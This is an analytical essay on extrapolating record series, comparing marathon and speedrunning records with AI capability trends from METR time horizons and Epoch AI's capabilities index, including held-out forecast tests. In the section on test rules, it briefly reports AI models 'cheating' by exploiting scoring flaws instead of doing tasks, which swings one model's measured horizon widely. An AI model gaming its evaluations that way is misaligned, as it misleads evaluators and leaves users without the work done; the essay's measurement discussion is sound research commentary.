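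The May 2032 date corresponds to a 10% chance of a runner breaking two hours. Monash University's own press release, *Stopwatch set for milestone marathon in 2032*, overstated this by saying that a runner would "likely" do so in that month. A forecaster who wanted an even chance would have had no clear date to give.

How surprising Sawe's record was also depends on whether the odds apply to a single date or to the whole period up to it. Interpolating between the published figures gives odds of about 1 in 18 for 2026. If that was the chance of a run under two hours at any time up to 2026, the record was a considerable surprise. If instead each year from 2019 had its own independent chance, the total chance by the end of 2026 would be about 27%, but it would reach 86% by 2040, which contradicts an eventual chance of only 1 in 2.

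A prediction interval describes one result at a given date, so Angus's eventual figure of 1 in 2 is probably the chance for a single record-level run after the curve has levelled off. Many such runs together would have a much better chance. To use Angus's odds to forecast when a barrier will first fall, a forecaster would have to combine the chances over all the attempts, which requires knowing how many there will be and how closely their results are related.

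Angus's model gave low odds because it included the steep falls of the 1950s and 1960s and assumed that progress would level off. *Outside* also made a much simpler calculation from the same record series. The record had fallen by 5 minutes 11 seconds since 1998, and at that rate somebody would run under two hours in six or seven years, in 2025 or 2026. *Outside* warned against relying on this, because larger prizes and new shoes had contributed to the fall and comparable gains might not follow. The calculation proved nearly exact, so the same records gave both an accurate date and a very late one, depending on the starting year and the assumed curve.

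Straight-line extrapolations of records have also failed badly. A 1992 article in *Nature* extended the men's and women's records and predicted that women would overtake men in the marathon in 1998. At the end of that year, the men's record was 2:06:05 and the women's was 2:20:47. Women had mostly been barred from marathons until the 1970s, and their early records fell quickly as more of them could compete. Angus's model had a similar problem with the women's records. It gave a 10% chance of a woman's time under 2:10 in January 1996, but no woman ran that fast until 2024.

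### Faster progress and new shoes

Most of the forecasts made before 2020 predicted too late a date, partly because progress sped up. The men's marathon record fell by about 12 seconds a year from 1998 to 2014 and by about 18 seconds a year from 2014 to 2026. If the earlier pace had continued after Dennis Kimetto's 2:02:57 in 2014, the record would have reached two hours in late 2029.

Racing shoes with thick, springy foam and a stiff plate are one likely reason. *Effect of Advanced Shoe Technology on the Evolution of Road Race Times* gives early 2017 as the date they became available. The timing fits, but a change in the record's pace is not enough to separate the effect of shoes from that of training, prize money or better-organised races. Since many elite runners adopted similar shoes, the gain should last, so a forecaster could treat it as a structural break.

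The effect of the latest shoe models is harder to establish. Connick, an exercise scientist at Queensland University of Technology, writes that nobody has independently measured how much the Adios Pro Evo 3 helps compared with other advanced shoes. A shoe may return more energy, but the runner still has to use it effectively. He attributes the London results to a combination of causes, including exceptional physiology and years of high-volume training. Temperatures between 13 and 17°C also helped. These causes are hard to separate because the fast runners in London shared several of them.

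### The same line through both series

The next table compares forecasts from the annual bests in Martin's list with forecasts from the official records. To isolate the choice of series, everything else is kept the same: both series end in 2011, and each forecast comes from a least-squares line through times in seconds.

| Series | Starting in 1988 | Starting in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual bests | 2032 | 2031 |
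| Annual bests, with 2:03:38 for 2011 | 2033 | 2034 |
| Running best | 2036 | 2031 |
| Record-setters | 2037 | 2030 |

The trend in annual bests reaches two hours before the trend in record-setters when the data start in 1988, but after it when they start in 1998. Moving the start by ten years changes the forecast from record-setters by seven years and the forecast from annual bests by only one.

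Belayneh Dinsamo's 1988 record of 2:06:50 causes most of this difference. It was at least 71 seconds faster than the best time in each of the next five years. It strongly influences the slope for the record-setters because it is one of only eight points, compared with 24 in the annual bests, and comes ten years before the next record. Starting the trend in 1998 excludes Dinsamo's time.

Replacing Mutai's 2:03:02 in Boston with Makau's official record delays the annual-best forecast by one year with the earlier start and by almost three with the later one. A forecast from annual bests is less affected by an old outlier, but the forecaster still has to decide which races to include.

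All eight forecast dates are at least four years too late. The forecast based on record-setters from 1998 comes closest, but this is weak evidence for using records. A line through annual bests is expected to lag behind the first crossing, and progress after 2011 was faster than the trend in either series. A more optimistic forecast does better in such a period, whichever series it uses, just as a more pessimistic one would have done better for the mile after 1999.

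The published marathon forecasts don't provide many independent tests either, because the same race in London settled all of them and the same late speed-up affected most of them. If cold rain or a slow early pace had delayed the first official run under two hours until 2029, several forecasts that now look too late would have looked accurate.

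## How trend lines for AI models are built

An AI model has no score until someone chooses the tasks, runs the model on them and decides what counts as success, whereas a marathon is the same length for every runner. People who draw AI trend lines therefore affect the results as well as choosing which ones to fit. METR and Epoch AI publish enough detail for readers to trace how these decisions change the slope.

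### Which models enter the fit

METR's first trend line was based on 12 frontier models. Kwa and colleagues also tested four models that they called near-frontier, but they gave no rule for telling the two groups apart. METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, doesn't define "state of the art" either.

METR seems to label a model state of the art when its horizon is longer than that of every earlier model. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists 15 models that METR had given this label. Their horizons rise with each release, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, 94 minutes for o3, 109 for Grok 4, 138 for GPT-5 and 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Claude Opus 4, which came out after o3 but had a shorter horizon of 86 minutes, isn't on the list.

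The one exception is Claude Opus 4.1, which the list omits even though it beat Grok 4 by five minutes, at 114 minutes, and came out two days before GPT-5. METR may have revised one of the values later, or it may use judgement in close cases. The omission matters little, since the intervals for Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 both run from less than an hour to more than three and a half hours.

Epoch AI says it fits one line to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, and another to all other models. Each line uses only models that had the best score in their class on release. Reasoning models have set every overall record since o1-mini in September 2024, so their line also runs through the overall record-setters. But five of the ten models on the other line came out after o1-mini and scored below the overall record at the time. That line's slope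 of 6 points a year therefore describes progress only among non-reasoning models, while the overall record was rising faster.

Epoch AI also excludes any model with results on fewer than four benchmarks, so a very capable but little-tested model cannot set a record on the index.

### Fitting the line and stating the uncertainty

METR's method has two stages. The first estimates each model's horizon from its successes and failures, using the curve

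chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a skilled human, *h* is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. The second stage is a regression of log *h* on the model's release date.

Kwa and colleagues measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, creating 10,000 new data sets by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks, then individual attempts. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks METR used but not in which models companies released, because the same models appear in every new data set. Kwa and colleagues resampled the models separately when they extrapolated the trend.

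They were more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. An unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon, which raises the line but changes its slope much less. The slope also matters more for a long forecast. In one of their examples, the trend reaches tasks of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after the release of o1. That date would come 0.6 years later if the horizons were really half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

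Epoch AI's second stage fits a straight line directly to the index, with no logarithm needed. Ordinary least squares on the 13 record-setting reasoning models in its table of 1 September 2026 gives a slope of 14.2 points a year, which matches Epoch's published 14. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and then adds the scatter of models around each line. The line is at 170.0 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.4.

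That interval applies to a model that sets a record on that date. It doesn't give the probability that any model will do so. The running best is slightly below the line most of the time, because it stays flat between records while the line keeps rising. From September 2024 to June 2026, the standing record was about 32 days old on average, so it was a little over one point below the line.

### The choice of starting date

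METR's data give very different doubling times depending on where the data start. The last column of the next table applies each doubling time starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes on its release in November 2025.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
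| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

Starting the trend line later tracks recent progress more closely but leaves fewer models to fit. Kwa and colleagues said they had low confidence in the faster trend because they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, counts six and treats the update as confirmation that progress has sped up.

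The update is weaker evidence than that, because METR changed the tasks as well as adding models. It expanded the task suite from 170 to 228, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two sets of models mostly overlapped. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two trends do not measure quite the same thing. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but that fit still used the old estimates for the three oldest models.

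The January figures are also slightly out of date. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026 and had added several models by May, according to its tracking page.

The starting date matters more the further one extrapolates. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) fitted an exponential curve to METR's 80% horizons for 2019 to 2025, meaning the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. They found a doubling time of about seven months and concluded that by 2030 AI would be roughly 200 times as capable as GPT-5. Over the same four and a half years, the doubling time since 2023 would give a factor of more than 5,000, and the one since 2024 about 300,000. (These two doubling times are for the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate over the full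 period.) All three factors refer to the length of tasks, so a factor of 200 does not mean that a model is 200 times as capable in general. O'Neill and colleagues add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

Epoch's line is less sensitive to its first point. Dropping o1-mini, the earliest of the 13 models, lowers the slope only from 14.2 to 13.9. Starting with GPT-5 in August 2025 raises the slope to 16.7, but that fit covers only ten months.

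### Annual and quarterly bests on the ECI

Epoch's table covers models released since the start of 2023, so a trend line can be fitted to annual bests from the same scores. The best of 2023 was GPT-4 with 126.2, released in March. The best of 2024 was o1 with 142.7 and the best of 2025 was GPT-5.2 Pro with 155.1, both released in December. The best of 2026 in the table is Claude Fable 5 with 162.5, released in June. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, but it came out on 3 September, two days after Epoch accessed the data.

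The forecaster can date each score by its year alone or by the day of release. Slopes are in points per year.

| Series | Points | Dated by period | Dated by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual bests, 2023–2025 | 3 | 14.4 | 10.4 |
| Annual bests, 2023–August 2026 | 4 | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| The same with GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Quarterly bests, July 2024–June 2026 | 8 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Record-setters, September 2024–June 2026 | 13 | – | 14.2 |

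Dating models by year gives the steeper line because it treats GPT-4 and o1 as one year apart, when they were 21 months apart. This hardly matters in athletics, where most events have a season and the series run for decades. When a series has only three or four data points and scores rise by more than ten points a year, an error of a few months in the dates changes the slope noticeably.

A separate problem is that the final year is incomplete. The 2026 entry stops in August, so it has had less time to rise than the other three annual bests. Adding it cuts the slope from 14.4 to 12.1, and one more model then raised the slope to 13.5. Anyone who fits annual bests should either leave out the current year or date that year's best model by its release.

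Even with correct dates, four data points give only a rough estimate of the slope. The estimate of 12.1 points a year has a 95% interval of about 6 to 18. The annual rises also depend on where each year starts and ends. In calendar years, the annual best rose by 16.5, then 12.4, then 7.4 points, which looks like a steady slowdown. In years that end in August, the same models give rises of 3.8, 20.0 and 12.5 points.

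Quarterly bests are a reasonable compromise. They give four times as many points as annual bests and misdate a model's release by at most three months. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second of 2026, every quarter's best was also a new record, as one would expect when progress is fast relative to the scatter, so the quarterly slope is close to Epoch's.

The quarterly bests also show declines, which the records leave out. In 2023 they fell from 126.2 to 121.9, 121.1 and 118.3, because no new model matched GPT-4. Over all 14 quarters from the start of 2023, the quarterly bests rise by 13.7 points a year and the running best by 12.4. The running best rises more slowly because it stays at GPT-4's high score throughout the first year.

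Quarterly bests also depend on which side of a quarter boundary a release date falls. Epoch's table dates the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to January 2024. Moving it to the fourth quarter of 2023 would raise that quarter's best from 118.3 to 126.0 and cut the 14-quarter slope to 13.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 31 March 2025, and if it had come out a day later, the first quarter of 2025 would have had no record. Companies often release several versions of one model within months, so neighbouring quarters are not independent, and eight quarters contain less information than eight separate results would.

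### How test rules decide what is a record

Unlike sporting bodies, which decide before a race which performances count, AI evaluators often have to decide after the test. Their decision can determine whether a model set a record.

Close records can depend on the software that gives a model its tools and manages the exchange between them. METR switched this software from Vivaria to Inspect with its January update. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. GPT-5, released less than eight weeks earlier, had 138 with Vivaria. Sonnet 4.5 therefore did not set a record under Vivaria, but it would appear to in a list that combined its Inspect result with GPT-5's Vivaria result. METR found that the two systems gave similar results overall, and each of these horizons has an interval far wider than the 42-minute difference between Sonnet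 4.5's two results.

The gap was larger for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7% with its standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. Either score was a record, so the choice between them affects which later models count as record-setters. No later model can realistically beat 99.9%, but if the running best uses 62.7%, a model that scores 70% on the standard set-up will set the next record. The two scores came out on the same day, so it would be a mistake to connect them on a trend line as progress.

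When a model has been tested in several ways, Epoch AI always uses the highest score on each benchmark to capture what the model can do at its best. This favours models that people have tested in many settings, because each extra attempt is another chance of a high score.

Epoch treats OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which spend more computation on each answer, as separate models. Five of the 13 record-setters are Pro versions. Without them, three ordinary versions become record-setters, and the slope falls from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year. A forecaster who cares about what the best available system can do should keep the Pro versions, but there is a case for leaving them out to compare like with like.

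Cheating can change the result far more. A model sometimes exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR uses other AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag such attempts, and several people then review them and settle the scores. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. Claude Mythos Preview already had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so Sol set a record only under the two higher estimates.

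The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, which equals more than a year of progress even at METR's fastest doubling time. The two higher figures are also far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. If the trend is meant to show what models can do for a user, it seems best to count cheating as failure, because the user would not get the work done. Using a slightly wrong rule throughout is better than changing the rule partway through the trend line.

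Less visible choices about scoring and testing can also change where a model is plotted. Kwa and colleagues counted each attempt as a success or a failure. When they gave partial credit instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They also spent two to three engineer-weeks on getting good results from o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much less on the other models. GPT-3 was no longer available to test, so they used a model that OpenAI described as equivalent and gave it GPT-3's release date.

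### Measurement error in the highest score

Race times are measured almost exactly, so the luck in a sporting record comes from the performance. An AI model's score also includes measurement error. When several models have similar ability, the one with the highest score probably has a positive error, so the best score tends to overstate that model's ability.

The top four models in Epoch's table show how much measurement error could inflate the highest score. Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 points, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, Claude Opus 5 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1. Their 90% intervals are about six points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.8 points. If the four models were equally capable and their errors were independent and normal, the highest score would exceed their true level by 1.9 points on average, or about seven weeks of progress.

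The real effect is probably smaller. Four independent errors of this size would typically spread the scores over 3.7 points, but these four scores are within 1.4 points of one another. The models were evaluated on many of the same tests, so they presumably share much of the error, and an error that raises every score equally does not affect which model scores highest.

A constant overestimate raises the trend line without changing its slope. If the error bars widen, or more models compete closely for the lead, the overestimate grows and the line becomes steeper. Error bars at the top show some sign of widening. Epoch's interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. Retesting the winner on new tasks would remove the bias, because the new score would have played no part in choosing the winner.

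The uncertainty is larger for METR's horizons. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings, or six months of progress at one doubling every 88.6 days. The measurements are least reliable for long tasks, because METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

Records set by small margins are the least reliable. GPT-5 Pro entered Epoch's list by beating GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point. A later estimate can also nearly erase a large lead. On METR's original tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon 57% longer than the first version's (8.5 minutes against 5.4). On the new tasks, it was 3% longer (3.6 minutes against 3.5).

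Such revisions are routine on the ECI because every new result is included in a joint estimate of all the scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which dates an acceleration to April 2024, gave Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 points, but the September 2026 table gives it 153.1. A forecaster should therefore take the whole series from one edition of the index. Adding a new model's score to an old table, as in the GPT-6 Astra example, is only a rough check.

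### Scores with a ceiling

Suppose that a model's score on a test is 50% in one year, 73% in the next and 88% in the third. A straight line through these scores predicts 108% for the fourth year, and an exponential curve predicts 120%. Neither is possible. An S-shaped curve such as the logistic,

score = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *s*)))

fits all three scores and predicts 95%. Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed, and *s* is the date when the score passes half the ceiling. Progress on such a test slows near the top even if models improve as fast as ever, because there are few questions left to gain.

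Faulty questions can put the highest achievable score on a benchmark below 100%. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the easier tiers had errors. Epoch AI rescales the scores on such tests so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. It also sets the score expected from guessing to zero. On a four-option multiple-choice test where the highest achievable score is 100%, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 60%.

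When the ceiling is unknown, the forecaster has to estimate it from the scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) did this for the running best on five benchmarks by fitting a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve (another S-shape, which slows more gradually). He chose between them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC is better.

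| Benchmark | Points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line | Ceiling of the chosen curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

Krakauer concluded that scores had risen together on all five tests and that different tests neared their ceilings at different times. This general pattern is convincing, but the choice of curve often isn't. For MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the three values differ by about one point, which is hardly any evidence. Because the S-curves have four parameters and the data only seven points, a standard correction for small samples would penalise the S-curves by another 17 points relative to the straight line and reverse the choice.

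Two of the five results are also useless for long forecasts, because the straight lines for GSM8K and MATH, both mathematics tests, must eventually pass 100%. The estimated ceiling for HumanEval, a programming test, is already above 100%. The AIC compares how well curves fit past data, regardless of whether their predictions are possible. Since scores can't exceed 100%, forecasters should build that limit into the curve and use the data to estimate only the speed and timing of progress.

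Another solution is to stop extrapolating single benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score follows an S-curve in the difference between capability and difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

For example, if two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160 and both have a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 would score 88% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 160 would score 98% and 50%. Further progress would then show up mainly on the harder benchmark. Models tested on both benchmarks link the two scales, so estimated capability can keep rising after scores on the easier benchmark reach their maximum.

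This removes the ceiling from the trend as long as somebody keeps adding harder benchmarks. If the best models score close to 100% on nearly every benchmark, they become hard to tell apart. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues call an oversimplification. METR's time horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so the two trend lines are not fully independent evidence.

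### Exponential or S-shaped horizons

A time horizon has no fixed maximum. Kwa and colleagues used an exponential curve, which accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. They found that a straight line and a hyperbolic curve both fitted poorly. They avoided curves with more parameters because they had so few models. S-curves were especially difficult to fit because their early part looks just like an exponential. METR adds that when all the data come from that part, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

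Growth could also become faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task human experts can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon. The trend would have to bend upwards to reach that point.

Ge and colleagues argued for an S-curve, which they fitted to the 15 leading models on METR's list. They put its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

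Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. They fitted their S-curve to the horizons in minutes, while METR fits the logarithms. In minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 17 minutes, while an error as large as GPT-2's entire horizon is two seconds. The fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models and very little on the first few. The S-curve also has an extra parameter.

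Later models have gone well beyond this S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. The record was then around 100 minutes, so the ceiling must be about 200. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. Its interval began at 110 minutes, below the ceiling, so that result alone did not refute the curve, but Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours did.

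Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. Each technology eventually levels off, but the product can look exponential while one takes over from another. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 in this model, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. They proposed the model to show how fragile such forecasts are. They did not claim it would be right, and still considered continued exponential growth plausible.

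By the middle of 2026, however, both curves were too low. Extrapolating from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a doubling time of 196 days gives a horizon of about six hours in July, but Mythos Preview had passed 16 hours by May. Either an S-curve with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling or an exponential with a shorter doubling time would fit the new data.

METR's tasks are no longer much help in choosing between records and annual bests, because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If every new model enters the series at 16 hours, the running best will level off even if progress continues, and a fitted S-curve will have a ceiling set by the tasks. Smith's treatment of quiet years as censored observations suggests a better way to handle such scores. A model at the limit of the tasks is also censored, but its true value lies above the limit instead of below it, so it should enter the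 likelihood as the probability of a horizon longer than 16 hours. This would keep the limit from flattening the trend, but it would not show how far above 16 hours the models are.

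## Forecasts tested on data held back

A curve that fits past scores closely can still forecast badly, as the S-curve for METR's horizons did. A *held-out test* measures forecast accuracy directly. The forecaster hides the later results, fits a trend to the earlier ones, extends it and checks it against the hidden results.

### Why the split must follow time

In machine learning, researchers usually choose the held-back data at random. In a time series, a random choice leaks information from the future into the forecast, as *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) explains, and makes the method look better than it is. The leak is especially bad for a running best, which can never get worse. The mile record was 3:43.13 in both 2009 and 2011, so anyone who knew those values could fill in 2010 exactly. A forecaster in 1999 who extended the old trend would have predicted about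 3:35 for 2010.

A fair test therefore fits the trend only to results from before the forecast date, and repeats this from several dates. With an *expanding window*, the forecaster fits the trend to the first few years, makes a forecast, adds the next year and refits. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer this design for short series because it uses the full history each time.

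In the made-up contest, a line fitted to the first five annual bests gives 60 for year 6. Refitting the line every year gives 62, 63.4 and 66.6 for years 7 to 9. The record in years 6 to 9 was 60, 61, 66 and 66, so the forecasts missed by an average of 1.0 points.

### The no-change baseline

A trend forecast is useful only if it beats a simpler one. For records, the natural baseline is to predict no new record. In the made-up contest, this baseline missed by 2.0 points on average, twice as much as the trend line, but that contest had a record in most years. When records are rarer, the baseline is hard to beat over short periods. The marathon record was broken in 37% of years from 1988 to 2014, which works out to just under 4% of months if every month had the same chance. At that rate, the baseline would have been exactly right about 96% of the time when forecasting one month ahead.

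Suppose a record is broken with probability *p*, and the new record beats the old one by *m*. A forecaster can predict either no change or the expected gain, *pm*.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | *pm* | *pm*² |
| Expected gain | 2*p*(1 − *p*)*m* | *p*(1 − *p*)*m*² |

At *p* = 4%, predicting the expected gain lowers the mean squared error by only 4% and nearly doubles the mean absolute error. Predicting the expected gain lowers the absolute error only when *p* is above one half. These figures assume that the forecaster knows *p* and *m* exactly. Over longer periods, *p* rises and the baseline gets weaker.

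The latest value is a good baseline for other series too. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 AI models on 12 sets of dated material and forecast each model's score on the next period's material. Repeating the latest score instead of averaging all past scores lowered the error by about a third with yearly data and about a fifth with monthly data. With monthly data, every method that modelled the series over time had a lower error than repeating the latest score. The AI models did not change, so the test concerns changes in the material, not progress at the frontier.

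### Speedrunning records

Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible, and each agreed set of rules for a game forms a category. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) used speedrunning world records to try to beat the no-change baseline, a problem Sevilla had left open in 2021. They collected 1,731 records from 25 categories, all those with at least 50 records among the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com in October 2022.

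Their model predicts how much each record improves on the one before. If *R*ₜ is the *t*-th record time in a category, then

log log(*R*ₜ / *R*ₜ₊₁) = α + β log *t* + ε

where ε is a normally distributed miss. For small improvements, log(*R*ₜ / *R*ₜ₊₁) is almost the same as the percentage gain. The typical gain is therefore *e*^α × *t*^β, which is a *power law*. If β is −1, the tenth improvement is typically a tenth as large as the first.

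Each category has its own α and β, but a *random-effects* model treats them as draws from normal distributions that all the categories share. Estimates for a category with few records can therefore use data from the others. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records of each category and estimated averages of −2.03 for α and −1.30 for β. With those values, the first improvement typically cuts the time by about 12% and the tenth by about 0.7%.

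They then forecast the size of the remaining 1,481 improvements and compared the random-effects model with three alternatives. One always predicted no improvement, another fitted the same power law to each category separately (the "fixed-effects" model), and the third was a moving average of past improvements that gave recent ones more weight. The separate fits and the moving average had an advantage because they could use every record up to the one being forecast, while the random-effects model used only the first ten. Erdil and Sevilla also gave the moving average the weights that worked best in hindsight.

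| Method | Squared-error measure (L²) | Mean absolute error (L¹) |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 3.332% | 0.768% |
| Random effects | 3.203% | 0.591% |
| Fixed effects | 3.221% | 0.615% |
| Moving average | 3.319% | 0.678% |

Compared with the no-improvement baseline, the random-effects model reduced the absolute error by 23% but the L² error by only 4%. Squaring gives most of the weight to a few very large improvements, which every method failed to predict. The L² gain was still highly significant (*p* < 10⁻⁵) because the model did better on almost every record. However, the test treats all 1,481 forecasts as independent, although they come from only 25 categories. The model's advantage over the moving average was not significant (*p* = 0.15).

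Sharing information between categories helped most when there was little data. With three records per category for fitting, the L² error was 3.29% for random effects and 3.54% for separate fits. With 30 records, the separate fits had a slightly lower error, at 1.25% compared with 1.27%.

The no-change baseline was bound to be wrong in this test because every target was a new record. In a second test, Erdil and Sevilla also modelled the time between records, combined this with the power law, and simulated the record eight weeks ahead. The L² error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for the no-change baseline, and the difference was again highly significant.

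This is better evidence that a trend can beat the baseline, but each forecast started on the day of a record. Busy periods have more of these days, so the test gave extra weight to times when another record was likely to follow soon. Forecasts from regular calendar dates would have been a harder test.

The early records also gave a misleading estimate of the slowdown. A fit to the first 50 records in each category gave an average β of −0.93, compared with −1.30 in the later fit. For the 40th improvement, the early fit gives a typical gain of 0.11% and the later fit gives 0.27%. The difference in β matters for long forecasts because record times approach a limit above zero only if β is below −1.

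Luck alone could not have produced the records. With a steady number of attempts and no progress, each wait between records would be about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Erdil and Sevilla found that the waits stayed about the same or grew slowly.

### Machine-learning benchmarks in 2023

Erdil and Sevilla then applied the method to AI results published up to November 2021. Their data contained 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, but the typical series was very short, and the longest had 13 improvements. For the forecasting test, they used the 254 benchmarks with at least four record results and hid the last improvement on each.

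They converted each error rate *p* into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that forecast error rates could not go below zero. On this scale, cutting an error rate from 50% to 27% is an improvement of one unit. They tried a power law and an exponential decline in the size of improvements.

| Method | L² error | L¹ error |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 24.04% | 16.9% |
| Exponential decline | 17.3% | 10.8% |
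| Power law | 16.93% | 10.61% |

Both models clearly beat the baseline, by about 30% on the L² measure, but the data could not show which kind of decline was right. As in the first speedrunning test, the baseline could not have been correct. The split also kept results in time order only within each benchmark, so the shared averages could include results from one benchmark that came after the hidden result on another. The model may therefore have had some information from the future.

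Erdil and Sevilla concluded that sudden large improvements were rare but possible. Improvements varied so much in size that the top of a 95% interval was about 55 times the bottom. Under their model, about one improvement in 50 would be more than seven times the typical size, and the model's actual errors matched that rate. They also thought benchmarks were far from saturated, because improvements shrank much more slowly (β = −0.57) than in speedrunning.

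That was in 2023. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues wrote that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. This doesn't contradict the finding that successive improvements shrink, because the power law depends on the number of records, not the time between them. The ECI shows the difference well because a one-point gain always means the same gain in log-odds on a given benchmark. In Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025, the first six improvements after GPT-4 averaged 2.7 points and took 21 months. The next six averaged 2.0 points but took only 11 months, so progress rose from about 9 points per year to about 13.

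None of these 12 improvements was one of the rare jumps. The largest, from o1-mini to o1, was 5.9 points, about three times the median. The absence of rare jumps fits the 2023 estimate, but at a rate of one in 50, even one would be unlikely among 12 improvements.

### Forecasts of frontier models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and forecast the next one. They counted errors only for frontier models.

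Forecasting benchmark scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 8.2 points when the researchers first forecast a general capability score, calculated from results on several benchmarks, and then converted it into a score on the benchmark in question. They fitted the trend over time only to frontier models but used all the models, including weaker ones, for the conversion. They expected these errors to be noisy because each group contained so few frontier models.

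Ho and colleagues tested a trend in general capability. Their scale is an earlier version of the ECI with different units. They estimated it from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 equaled about one year of this progress.

Ho and colleagues also tested what the same method would have predicted in autumn 2024 (their text gives the cut-off as September in one place and October in another). A straight line through the earlier frontier models slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after the October cut-off was a reasoning model, and the line contained no information about how fast such models would improve. They chose the date because it was close to a worst case, so the miss isn't typical of forecasts from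 other dates.

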